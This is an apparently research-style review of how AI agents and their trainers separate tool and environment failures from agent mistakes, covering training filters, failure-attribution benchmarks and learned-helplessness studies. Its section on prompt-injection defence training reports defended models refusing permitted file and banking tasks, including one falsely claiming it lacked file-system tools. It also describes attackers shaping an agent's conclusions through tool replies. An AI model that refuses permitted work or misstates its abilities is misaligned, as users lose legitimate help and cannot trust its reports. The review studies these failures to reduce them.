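It can also be unclear whether the agent or the environment caused a timeout. *Maco-RL* holds the agent responsible, giving zero reward on office tasks and a 20% penalty on the others. This discourages endless repetition, but a slow server could also push a good run over the limit. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains agents to fix software, found that about 24.3% of the runs cut off before submitting an answer had already solved the problem. Scoring every cut-off run as a failure would penalize long runs, much as the per-step faults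 did in the earlier example.

The main objection to dropping every crashed run is that agents cause some of the crashes. Suppose a fast command crashes the machine in 30% of runs and succeeds in 80% of the rest, so it succeeds in 56% of all runs. A slower command never crashes the machine and succeeds in 70% of runs. If the developer drops all crashes, the fast command appears to succeed 80% of the time, and the model learns to prefer it even though it is more dangerous and succeeds less often.

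Pu and colleagues' rule, which drops only faults that the server attributes to itself, is meant to avoid this. They acknowledge that the attribution is a rule of thumb, and they know of no way to make it exact when an agent can run any code on the same system. A wrong attribution can hide the agent's errors or punish it for the server's. Such mistakes mattered more in their second experiment, on software repair, where a crash or timeout earned −0.2 and a wrong answer earned 0.

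In *Maco-RL*, a language model that graded office tasks treated invalid tool calls too leniently, which contributed to repeated collapses in training. The team tightened the checks, shortened the runs and gave malformed calls an immediate zero. Training then stayed stable for 100 steps.

Even a perfect filter has two drawbacks. First, it removes more long runs than short ones, because long runs meet more faults. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a fault, the filter would drop about 39% of 100-step runs and 5% of 10-step runs. The model would still learn the right lesson from the remaining long runs, but it would have fewer of them to learn from. Second, the filter removes the runs in which the agent could have learned to handle an outage, and an agent that can switch to another method when a tool fails has no reason to avoid the tool.

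Two other approaches keep more of this experience. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trains agents that analyse satellite images by having them imitate recorded runs. It leaves out the turns that contain errors but keeps the later turns in which the agent diagnoses the problem and recovers. After an infrastructure fault, *Belayer* (2026) restores the environment and the model's context to the same earlier point so that the run can continue. Restoring only one would leave the agent with a context that didn't match its environment.

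### Training against hostile instructions

Attackers can also mislead an agent on purpose by planting text in a web page or file to make the agent disobey its user. This is known as prompt injection. Developers use examples of hostile and harmless text to train models to resist it. The training is meant to teach a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, but the model may instead learn to distrust ordinary tool use.

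Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, compared models with and without such training on 97 harmless tasks involving files, messages, banking and travel. They tested three defences: StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. Each agent had ten steps, and the software prompted it to try again after a refusal or an invalid action.

| Model | Defence training | Failed at the first step | Ran out of steps |
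|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

At the first step, the agent had seen only its instructions and the user's request, so no tool result could have caused the failure. Most of the StruQ models' failures were invalid actions, while all of the SecAlign models' failures were refusals.

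In one task, the user asked for the quarterly report in a documents folder. The Llama model without SecAlign training listed the files and found the report in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it had no ability to interact with file systems, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so, and it kept refusing until it ran out of steps. It made this false claim about its abilities without any earlier failure in the session. In another task, the SecAlign version of Mistral checked a bank balance correctly, then refused nine times to make the transfer the user requested. That looks more like over-caution, since the agent had just used the banking tools successfully.

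Li and Zhao think the models learned to react to surface features of the training examples rather than to real threats. A test on 61 harmless technical documents supports this. The SecAlign version of Llama refused only 1 of the 30 documents that used words such as "override" in ordinary contexts, but 14 of the 31 that used them alongside security terms.

The training examples may also have rewarded stopping. In the example Li and Zhao describe, a user asks for a file's contents and the file includes a hostile instruction. In the preferred response, the model refuses to follow the instruction but never gives the user the contents. A model trained on many such examples could learn that refusing is the safest response whenever files are involved.

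First-step and whole-task results measure different problems. The StruQ version of Llama started with a valid action on only 22.7% of tasks but completed 80.4%. It must have recovered from a failed first step on more than half of all tasks, so the failure was not a general inability to use tools. The SecAlign version of Mistral started with a valid action on 53.6% of tasks but completed only 1%, so many of its failures came after the first step.

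Those later failures are harder to attribute to harmless content. To test for oversensitivity, Li and Zhao added phrases resembling hostile instructions to about 30% of the tool results. The models also always wrote their most likely text and could see their earlier refusals, which probably encouraged repetition. Even without defence training, the Mistral model ran out of steps on almost half the tasks.

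A format mismatch could explain some of the invalid actions, because StruQ uses special tags that the agent software might not recognize. Li and Zhao removed the tags before reading the model's actions, and most of the invalid outputs they inspected had other problems. They did this check only for StruQ. SecAlign's explicit refusals can't be parsing errors, though an unfamiliar prompt format could still have made them more likely.

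Meta SecAlign shows that defence training doesn't have to do this much damage. Its model completed 85.6% of tasks, and 89.7% when the software labelled tool results as untrusted input, which is how the model was designed to be used. But the comparison figure of 86.6% comes from the older Llama-3, not the Llama-3.1 that Meta SecAlign is built on. If Llama-3.1 was better at these tasks before the defence training, the comparison understates the loss.

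All the models in the experiment had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Li and Zhao expect larger models to learn similar shortcuts, though perhaps to a different degree. A larger model might be better at separating a hostile instruction from the task around it, so the 99% figure isn't a reliable estimate for current commercial agents.

### The case for "learned incapacity"

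*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* suggests that training can produce something like helplessness in ordinary conversation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for responses that people prefer. The paper proposes that a model which repeatedly gets low rewards for its answers on sensitive subjects will stop trying to answer, even when it could.

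The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean between the researcher and an unnamed commercial model in December 2025. The model readily analysed the prospects of a recruitment start-up and its competitors. When asked about its own provider, it often declined to answer, saying it had no access to internal documents. It had analysed the other companies without such documents, and it agreed that treating its provider differently looked inconsistent. It also discussed the same behaviour when the researcher attributed it to a fictional model.

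The conversation is reasonable evidence of selective refusal. The model could clearly analyse companies, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain why it stopped. But the questions weren't closely matched, because judging whether a provider deliberately steers customers towards a more expensive product requires different evidence from judging whether a start-up can compete. A model may have good reason to be less confident when judging the provider.

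The causal claim is much weaker. The study argues that learned incapacity fits the whole pattern better than three other explanations: a keyword filter, a real lack of information, and caution about legal liability. But it acknowledges that it can't trace the refusals to particular training data, rewards or safeguards. A hidden instruction from the provider could have produced the same refusals without changing the model's weights.

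The design makes these explanations hard to separate. Refusals became more common after about turn 30, but so did sensitive questions, and the researcher was pressing the model about its contradictions. The researcher also chose the material because it contained selective refusals. The model's account of hidden rules is weak evidence, since it was responding to leading questions and couldn't inspect its training.

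A mathematical model in the study doesn't help to settle the cause. In it, refusal is more likely when "alignment pressure" exceeds "competence", but the researcher inferred the gap between them from the same labelled responses that the model is supposed to explain. The researcher also chose a setting that put the average probability of one type of response, in which the AI reflected on its own role, at about 0.5 on the turns labelled that way. The study then interprets probabilities near 0.5 as a sign that the AI was between two states, although the setting largely ensured that result.

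Li and Zhao's experiment is stronger on this point because it compared defended and undefended models on the same tasks. A similar comparison for learned incapacity would ask a model the same questions before and after the relevant training, in fresh conversations without hidden instructions. If the model refused questions about the provider only after training, the training would be the likely cause. The provider may have wanted the model to decline, so the refusals would count as over-caution only if answering was safe and useful.

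## Telling a broken world from a lack of competence

A developer who drops faulty runs from training can check server logs to see what went wrong. An agent in the middle of a task usually can't, so it has to work out from its own results whether its tools are broken or it is using them badly. It can't tell from its success rate, but it can often find out by taking a few well-chosen actions.

### Two explanations for one success rate

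Suppose a search succeeds only if the agent writes a good query, which it does with probability $c$, and the service is working, which has probability $r$. If the two are independent, the agent's success rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = c \times r.$$

An agent that writes good queries 90% of the time, using a service that works half the time, succeeds on 45% of its searches. So does an agent that writes good queries half the time, using a service that works 90% of the time. If $c$ is the probability that a query is good and $r$ is the probability that the service works, the probability of getting $k$ successes in $n$ searches depends only on the product $cr$. A thousand more searches would therefore give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but no evidence for one explanation over the other. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. From a 45% success rate, the agent can infer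 only that $cr$ is 0.45, which means $c$ and $r$ are both at least 0.45, because neither can be above 1.

The right response depends on which explanation is true. If both agents switched to a service that works 99% of the time, the agent that writes good queries would succeed on 89% of its searches, and the agent that writes poor ones on only 50%.

To separate its competence $c$ from the service's reliability $r$, an agent needs an observation that depends on only one of them. A query it knows to be valid tests only the service. If that query fails half the time, $r$ is about 0.5 and $c$ must be about 0.9. Timing also helps, because outages cause failures that cluster in time. Twenty failures in a row between 10:00 and 10:40 are stronger evidence of a service problem than twenty scattered through the day. But an agent's mistakes can cluster too, since a model that has written a bad query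 may copy it in later attempts.

### Three failures and a test call

Suppose an agent starts out 80% sure that it is competent at a certain kind of search. When the search service is up, a competent agent succeeds on 90% of tries and an incompetent one on 30%. The agent also thinks there is a 5% chance that the service is down for the whole session. It tries three searches, and all fail.

An agent that ignores the possibility of an outage compares two numbers. A competent agent would fail three times with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, and an incompetent one with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$. By Bayes' rule, its belief that it is competent falls to

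$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.343} \approx 0.01.$$

An agent that allows for outages knows that both kinds of agent would fail every time if the service were down. The probability of three failures is then $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051$ for a competent agent and $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.343 \approx 0.376$ for an incompetent one. Its belief in its own competence falls only to

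$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.051}{0.8 \times 0.051 + 0.2 \times 0.376} \approx 0.35.$$

The agent then makes a test call with a query it knows is valid. This call always fails when the service is down and fails 1% of the time when it is up. The table shows how likely each possibility is at each stage.

| Possibility | At the start | After three failures | If the test call then fails | If the test call then works |
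|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, service up | 76% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Competent, service down | 4% | 34.5% | 79.0% | 0% |
| Incompetent, service up | 19% | 56.2% | 1.3% | 98.8% |
| Incompetent, service down | 1% | 8.6% | 19.7% | 0% |

The agent's belief in its competence returns to about 0.79 if the test call fails and drops to about 0.01 if the call works.

Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. The agent's competence and the state of the service were independent at the start, but once the searches have failed, evidence for one explanation makes the other less likely. A failed test call makes an outage about 99% likely, and an outage would have stopped the searches however good the agent was. The three failures are therefore almost no evidence about its ability, and its belief in its own competence returns to nearly where it started. The belief doesn't rise above that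 level, because failing during an outage isn't evidence of skill either. A successful test call rules out the outage and leaves the agent with the belief it would have held if it had never considered one.

The result depends heavily on how common the agent thinks outages are. If it gives them a 1% chance instead of 5%, three failures lower its belief in its competence to 0.11. If it gives them a 20% chance, the same failures lower it only to 0.63. Even an agent that reasons perfectly from its assumptions will therefore tend to blame itself if its training or instructions taught it that tools never break, and to excuse itself if it expects them to break.

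More failures can restore the agent's confidence. In this example, its belief in its competence is lowest after two failures, at 0.32, and climbs to 0.49 after five and 0.72 after ten. Even an incompetent agent would probably have succeeded at least once in ten tries, so ten failures suggest an outage. Counting results helps here, unlike in the earlier example, because incompetence, unlike an outage, doesn't stop every search. If an incompetent agent never succeeded, the belief would stay at about 0.17 no matter how many failures followed.

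The calculation also assumes that the agent made three separate attempts. If it sent the same query three times, and that query was wrong for the service, the second and third failures add no evidence, though three identical errors in the agent's record may look like strong evidence. The agent should then count one failure and put its competence at about 0.45.

### Kelley's three questions

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people trace an effect to whatever is present when it happens and absent when it doesn't. To explain someone's behaviour, they ask whether other people behave the same way in that situation, whether the person behaves this way only in that situation, and whether the person does so every time. An agent can ask the same questions about a failed search and take an action to answer each one.

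The agent can ask another agent to search, or read the service's status page, to find out whether others fail too. It can send the same query to another service to check whether it fails only with this service, and retry later to check whether it fails every time. The table shows how each action would change the agent's belief in its competence, starting from 0.35 after the three failures.

| Action | Belief if it works | Belief if it fails |
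|---|---|---|
| Make a test call with a valid query | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Have an unrelated agent search | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Have a copy of the same agent search | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Search a second service | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Search again once any outage would be over | 0.62 | 0.07 |

These figures hold if the unrelated agent has an independent 80% chance of being competent, a copy has exactly the same ability as the original, and the second service has an independent 5% chance of being down.

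If another agent searches successfully, the service must be up, so an outage can't explain the original agent's failure, and it becomes more likely that the agent lacks competence. But if the original agent succeeds on a second service, it has shown some skill, and an outage on the first service becomes more likely (66%, up from 43%).

If a copy of the same model also fails, that is no better evidence of a broken environment than another failure by the original, because the two share the same weaknesses. In the AI Village, agents reproduced many bugs that were probably their own mistakes. A test by an agent from another developer would be more informative, and a test by a human volunteer more informative still.

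If retries keep failing, the cause is persistent, but it could still lie with either the agent or the service. The service may have closed, or the agent may be using the wrong field name every time. Status pages can also mislead, since the company that runs the service may update them late or report only the largest outages.

### What an error code proves

The strength of an error code as evidence depends on how often each possible cause would produce it. Suppose a service that is down returns a 503 on 80% of calls, while failed searches on a working service return one only 2% of the time. A single 503 would lower the example agent's belief in its competence from 0.80 to 0.76, while a single failure with no message would lower it to 0.45. The 503 lowers it less because bad queries rarely cause one.

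Some error codes also narrow down the cause of a failure. If the service returns an expired-token error, the network connection works and the service probably rejected the call before looking at the query, so the failure isn't evidence of how well the agent writes queries. A 400 error about an unknown field could mean that the agent made a mistake or that the service changed. The agent can find out which by sending the example query from the documentation. If that fails in the same way, the documentation is out of date.

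An error code is least reliable when it comes from software other than the software that failed, as with an error from an open circuit breaker. A timeout hardly distinguishes the causes, because the server may be slow or the agent may have asked for too much. If only its longest queries time out, the agent should suspect that it is asking for too much.

### How people learn from failures they may not have caused

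Even before trying anything, a learner may have a general belief about whether its actions have reliable effects. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, in *Psychiatry*, model helplessness as a belief that they don't. In the model, the learner predicts the chance of an outcome $r$ from an action $a$ by combining a general expectation $B(r)$ with its own experience:

$$P(r \mid a) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + N(a)}\,B(r) + \frac{N(r,a)}{\alpha + N(a)}.$$

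Here $N(a)$ is the number of times the learner has taken the action, and $N(r,a)$ is how many of those times led to $r$. When $\alpha$ is small, the learner expects an action to keep giving the same result, so it learns a lot from a few tries, whereas with a large $\alpha$ the learner expects results to vary and mostly sticks to its general expectation.

Suppose a search either works or fails, and the learner starts by expecting each outcome half the time. After one success, a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ expects the next search to work 95% of the time, while a learner with $\alpha = 10$ expects 55%. After one failure, their estimates are 5% and 45%, so the learner that believes it has little control is less pessimistic about the tool that failed. But it loses its reason to explore. Trying something new is worthwhile mainly because a good result can be repeated, and this learner doesn't expect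 it to repeat.

Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 healthy volunteers and 15 people with major depression, who made eight choices between slot machines in each of 100 imaginary casino rooms. The machines paid out erratically in the first 50 rooms and quite reliably in the rest. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about hopelessness chose as if they had less control, and this link was much stronger in the later, more reliable rooms. An agent behaves similarly when it keeps acting as if a service were down after it has recovered. But the groups were small, the depressed participants were older, and only the healthy volunteers played for money.

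The model treats control as predictability, which Huys and colleagues acknowledge is too simple. A service that returns a 503 to every query is perfectly predictable but gives the agent no control. The model also doesn't separate a broken world from a lack of competence. Results could vary because the machine is faulty or because the person using it is clumsy, so a belief about control is closer to an estimate of the product $cr$ than of either factor.

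Helplessness matters beyond one tool only if the belief spreads to other tools. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013) studied this spread in *Learned helplessness and generalization*. Such generalization can be reasonable. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a well-kept environment, where 5% of tools are broken, and a 10% chance that it is in a neglected one, where half are. Before trying any tools, it expects about 10% of them to be broken. If the first tool it tries is broken, it should raise that estimate to 29% for untried tools, and after two broken tools to 46%. The inference is sound, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid tools that work.

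People with major depression are less likely than others to repeat a choice that led to a reward or to avoid one that led to a loss, and a related model by Lieder and colleagues also reproduces this pattern. A learner would behave this way if it believed its choices had little effect on results.

Correct beliefs about causes may not be enough to prevent passivity. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, 93 people tried to keep a slider in a target zone by moving two other sliders. During training, some had precise control and others had weak, noisy control. In the test, everyone had precise control, but those who had trained with weak control made about 4.6 fewer moves on average. How well people identified the links between sliders didn't predict how much they acted, but they identified the links only slightly better than chance, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect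 of understanding. The size of the target zone, which affected how often people scored, made no significant difference to how much they acted. An earlier experiment had found that frequent rewards mattered more than control, so researchers haven't settled whether control or frequent rewards keep people trying.

Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, studied blame more directly in two experiments with 80 and 255 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants imagined mining for gold, repeatedly chose between two mines, and got either gold or rocks. The researchers told them how a hidden agent might interfere with the results. Participants learned less from outcomes they ascribed to the agent, which is reasonable because rocks are weak evidence of a poor mine if a thief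 probably took the gold.

*The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* used a similar task with 90 people of different ages. In a robber's territory, participants blamed bad outcomes mostly on the hidden agent. They did so less often in a sheriff's territory and rarely in a millionaire's. The order was reversed for good outcomes. In a later paper, *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues report that a Bayesian model best explains how people divide credit between their own actions and outside causes.

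An agent could follow the same principle by learning less from a failure the more likely it is that something else caused it. Suppose it rates its competence at 0.90 and normally moves the rating 30% of the way towards each result, so that a failure would lower it to 0.63. If the agent is 90% sure that an outage was to blame, it should move only 3% of the way, to 0.87. But if it is wrong about the cause, it will learn too slowly from its own mistakes. After ten failures that were its own fault, an agent that blamed an outage this strongly each time would still rate itself at 0.66, while the normal rule would have lowered the rating to 0.03. Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that its environment was hostile may have kept it from learning from its misclicks in the same way.

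*Internality and the internalisation of failure* (Mancinelli, Roiser and Dayan, 2021) describes the experiment that comes closest to an agent with a faulty tool. Its 35 participants had 14 seconds to steer a vehicle to a goal with the arrow keys. Each vehicle responded correctly to only some key presses and otherwise moved in a random direction. In half the blocks, vehicles took at most four steps per second instead of eight, however fast people pressed. Participants could miss a goal because they pressed too slowly, because they picked a goal that was too far away, or because of the vehicle.

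People who believed more strongly that they control what happens in their lives learned faster from failure that the distant, better-paid goals were out of reach. Those with a weaker sense of control kept attempting nearly impossible goals. When the vehicles were responsive, people with a strong sense of control also failed on fewer trials. Their sense of control seems to have led them to choose better goals rather than give up, but a correlation in 35 people can't show that it was the cause.

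All these learners need some experience to correct a mistaken belief. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* points out that initial beliefs matter especially in decisions about whether to act, because people learn what acting does only by acting. The hot stove effect therefore applies to beliefs about one's own control as well as to beliefs about tools.

### How well models find the cause of a failed run

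Researchers have tested how well language models can diagnose failed runs, a task known as automated failure attribution. A model acting as a judge reads the record of a failed run and names the step where it went wrong. The judge's task is easier than the agent's in one respect, because the judge is told that the run failed and is given a record of how it ended, but it can't try anything in the environment to test its diagnosis.

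Who&When is a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best of the original methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The benchmark's short runs average 9 steps and its long runs average 29.

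| Model | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |

The scores for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 such runs, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

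An agent's explanation of a failure may also leave out information that is present in the model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the failing step from this activity in small open models. On the short runs, a classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's activity was right 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time across the prompts tested. Part of the gap may come from training, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had none.

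High scores can be misleading too. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a rule that always blames the last step for the failure, without reading anything, is correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. On the other sets in the comparison, including both parts of Who&When, the best rule based only on position scored between 5% and 41%.

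The rule does well because of how the researchers defined the decisive step. In most of these failures, the agent handed the task back while it could still have reached the goal. No step had ruined the run, so the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to find the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one, and on those, naming the last step did little better than chance. We can't tell from the other 89% why the agents stopped, so they don't measure helplessness.

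Some of the judges' mistakes came from disagreement about what the question meant. One judge, Mistral-Small-24B, named the labelled step in 41% of runs on one set and 5% on another. When the researchers told it to treat the point where the agent gave up as decisive, its rates rose to 85% and 31%.

Human experts also disagree about which steps in a run were faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs, and their answers differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another considers it fine to start by writing code. The paper argues that benchmarks with one correct answer therefore make models look worse than they are. Whether something counts as an environment failure depends on what a fully competent agent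 would have encountered, so people who disagree about how such an agent would act can also disagree about whether the environment was at fault.

Judges seem particularly likely to overlook a broken environment. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the complete records of 50 failed runs, with a median length of 286,000 tokens. On first reading, it caught only 5% of the defects on the benchmark's side, such as service failures, outdated data and graders that didn't match the instructions. When the researchers asked it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read, it caught 50% after one more turn, with no false alarms, and two further turns brought no improvement.

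The missing evidence was in the record, but the judge had settled on another explanation before reading it. Asking the judge only to reconsider helped much less than asking it to search further. On the general task of naming the cause in these runs, Opus 4.8's score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.47 to 0.48 when it reconsidered and to 0.61 when it searched further. GPT-5.5, however, improved equally under both instructions. On short runs, where the judge had already read nearly everything, pressing it to continue made it worse, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the short Who&When runs fell from 52% to 44%. An agent that has just failed should therefore look for new evidence, because rethinking the same three errors may only lead it to abandon a correct answer.

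Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise the more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished run can't separate what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. They argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should restore the run to an earlier point, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue.

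ChainSWE tested how a damaged environment affects coding agents. The agents fixed a series of bugs, either in a project that still contained the damage from earlier fixes or in one that the researchers had reset to a correct state. They fixed 58.9% of bugs in the reset projects and 36.5% in the damaged ones. Because the same agents worked in both conditions, the difference measures the effect of the damage more cleanly than reading a record of their work could.

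A restored run can differ from the original even when their saved files are identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. The copies differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved files didn't include the position of the random number generator, so the tools failed at different moments. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the error.

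### Where the evidence runs out

An agent can reason well about failures only if it notices them. A search service that has lost half its index still returns a normal-looking list, so the agent never asks whether the service or its own search caused the missing results. As Huo and colleagues point out, the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later, and by then there are many more possible causes. The agent can check for such faults by searching for records it knows should be there. With half the index gone, one known record would still turn up half the time, but five would all turn up only about 3% of the time.

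An agent's suspicion is not much help by itself. At the rates Kraishan measured, if one result in twenty is wrong, only about a tenth of the results an agent questions will be wrong. Signals inside the model may do somewhat better at spotting runs that fail without an error. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far a model's internal activity departed from its activity in successful runs. When they compared a random failed run with a random successful one, the failed run scored as more abnormal 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 62% when they included only failed runs without any tool error.

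An attacker who controls a tool's replies can choose what the agent concludes. In the worked example, if the attacker blocked the agent's real queries but let the test call through, the agent would put its own competence at 0.01. If the attacker blocked both, the agent would blame an outage and switch to a backup service, which the attacker might also control. A test call is good evidence only if whatever blocks the real queries would block the test too. An agent can make this more likely by using a test that looks like an ordinary query. It can also check through a channel the attacker can't reach, such as a message to the person running it.

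Suspecting an attack can also lead an agent to wrong conclusions. An outage and an attack would both produce three failures, so the failures don't change which is more likely. If outages have a 5% chance and attacks a 0.01% chance, an outage is still 500 times as likely after the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong partly by treating successful searches as a sign of selective filtering. If an agent thinks its adversary could produce any result, it shouldn't treat any result as strong evidence that the adversary exists.

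The line between agent and environment blurs when coping with faults is part of the job. Let $h$ be the chance that an agent completes its task when its main tool is down, perhaps by using a backup. Its success rate is then

$$P(\text{success}) = r\,c + (1-r)\,h.$$

Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time when its tool works and never when it fails ($c = 0.9$, $h = 0$), while another succeeds 80% and 60% of the time ($c = 0.8$, $h = 0.6$). If the tool works 95% of the time, the first agent does better overall, at 86% against 79%. If it works half the time, the second does better, at 70% against 45%. No single number for competence describes both agents. For agents that repair computing infrastructure, like those in InfraBench, fixing a broken environment is the task.

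An agent that correctly blames a failure on an outage may therefore still have something to learn from it, such as to try a backup sooner next time.

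## How to test whether an agent has learned a false lesson

To find out whether tool failures taught an agent something false about its abilities, researchers have to repair the tools and then watch what the agent does. Its score while the tools are failing isn't enough, because the failures can lower the score without changing what the agent believes about itself. Suppose a task needs five working calls, each call fails 40% of the time, and the agent retries every failed call once. Even an agent that makes no mistakes and never loses confidence will finish only 42% of such tasks.

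The same goes for effort, since an agent that makes fewer calls during an outage may be sensibly saving time.

### Retrying, switching and stopping

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has the closest existing design. Its software sits between an agent and its tools in existing benchmarks, mostly of customer-service work, and controls which response to a failure is correct. In some episodes, the necessary tool works apart from random faults, so retrying can succeed. In others, the software blocks one of two equivalent tools for the whole episode, so the agent has to switch. In the rest, it blocks every route to the goal, so the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

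Purely random faults make it hard to tell good decisions from bad ones. An agent that retries everything can look skilled because a fault happened to clear on the next call, while an agent that made a reasonable choice can seem to have chosen badly because the fault persisted.

Calls to tools that aren't blocked work normally 60% of the time. Otherwise the agent meets one of nine faults.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Share of calls |
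|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "Error: request timed out after 30s" | 6% |
| Rate limit | HTTP 429 | 5% |
| Server error | HTTP 500, 502 or 503 | 5% |
| Malformed response | Garbled output | 4% |
| Login error | HTTP 401 or 403 | 3% |
| Changed schema | An unknown or missing field | 3% |
| Missing data | Empty values in important fields | 5% |
| Stale data | An old status, such as "pending" for a delivered order | 4% |
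| Wrong data | Numbers that are off by 10% to 25% | 5% |

An episode contains at most five random faults, and no tool fails at random more than twice in a row, so a third try on an unblocked tool always works. Chen and colleagues call this a deliberately severe stress test rather than an estimate of how often real services fail.

Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks. The largest fall was on a set of retail tasks, where Qwen3-4B's success rate dropped from 71.9% to 25.2%. The only rise was on a set of 50 tasks and was small enough to be noise.

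These drops show how much harm the faults did, but not what the agents came to believe, because faults could occur until the end of each episode and the next episode started afresh. On 402 retail tasks, Qwen3-4B took an average of 10.3 steps with faults and 11.9 without. Discouragement could explain the shorter runs, but the agent could also have accepted wrong data and finished early.

### Bayesian Tool Memory

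Chen and colleagues tried to improve recovery in two ways. The first, Bayesian Tool Memory, is a block of text in the agent's instructions that lists which tools can replace each other and gives rules, such as retrying at least once before doing anything else. It also gives an estimate, for each tool and fault, of how often the agent completed its task after meeting that fault. The second was reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks, with the memory present during training. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates on the 402 tasks held back from training.

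| | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With the memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| After training, memory removed | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| After training, with the memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The memory helped more than the training did, and the two together helped most. Neither made a measurable difference when the tools worked. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the benefit of training would vary between runs.

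Much of the memory's benefit came from its fixed parts, the rules and the list of replacements. On the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, these raised the success rate from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the estimates alone raised it only to 24.9%. The memory also raised the success rate by 18 to 25 points when the error was visible (a timeout, rate limit, server error or malformed response), but lowered it by 4.6 points when the error was hidden (wrong data).

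An agent could also learn a false lesson from the estimates in this memory. They measure how often the agent finished its task after a given error, which depends on the agent's skill as well as on the tool. An agent that handles timeouts badly would end up with a low estimate for a tool that usually works on the next try, and the instructions would then lead it to switch to another tool. The rule about retrying first limits this problem. In the experiment, the memory also updated its estimates using the benchmark's result for each episode, which an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have.

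### Why correct stopping earned nothing

During training, a completed task earned up to 1 point, and an uncompleted one earned up to 0.3 for getting some of the required actions right. When every route was blocked, stopping promptly therefore earned no more than carrying on. The benchmarks' own graders don't reward stopping promptly either, because they check only whether the agent completed the task.

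If Chen and colleagues had rewarded stopping, an agent might have earned the reward by quitting tasks it could have finished. They included the impossible episodes in training but not in the evaluation. After this training, the agent handed 33.3% of episodes to a person, up from 23.7%. This figure counts sensible and premature handovers together, but a test for helplessness has to distinguish them.

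*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by scoring tasks in pairs. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should do and a nearly identical one that it should decline or ask about. The two differ in one detail, such as a contradictory fact in a file or a tool that has stopped working. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can expect at most 25%.

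None of the 17 models did well. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of pairs right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined, so they erred mostly towards acting. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at declining than at acting. On the pairs involving tool failure, scores ranged from 25.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1% for GPT-5.5.

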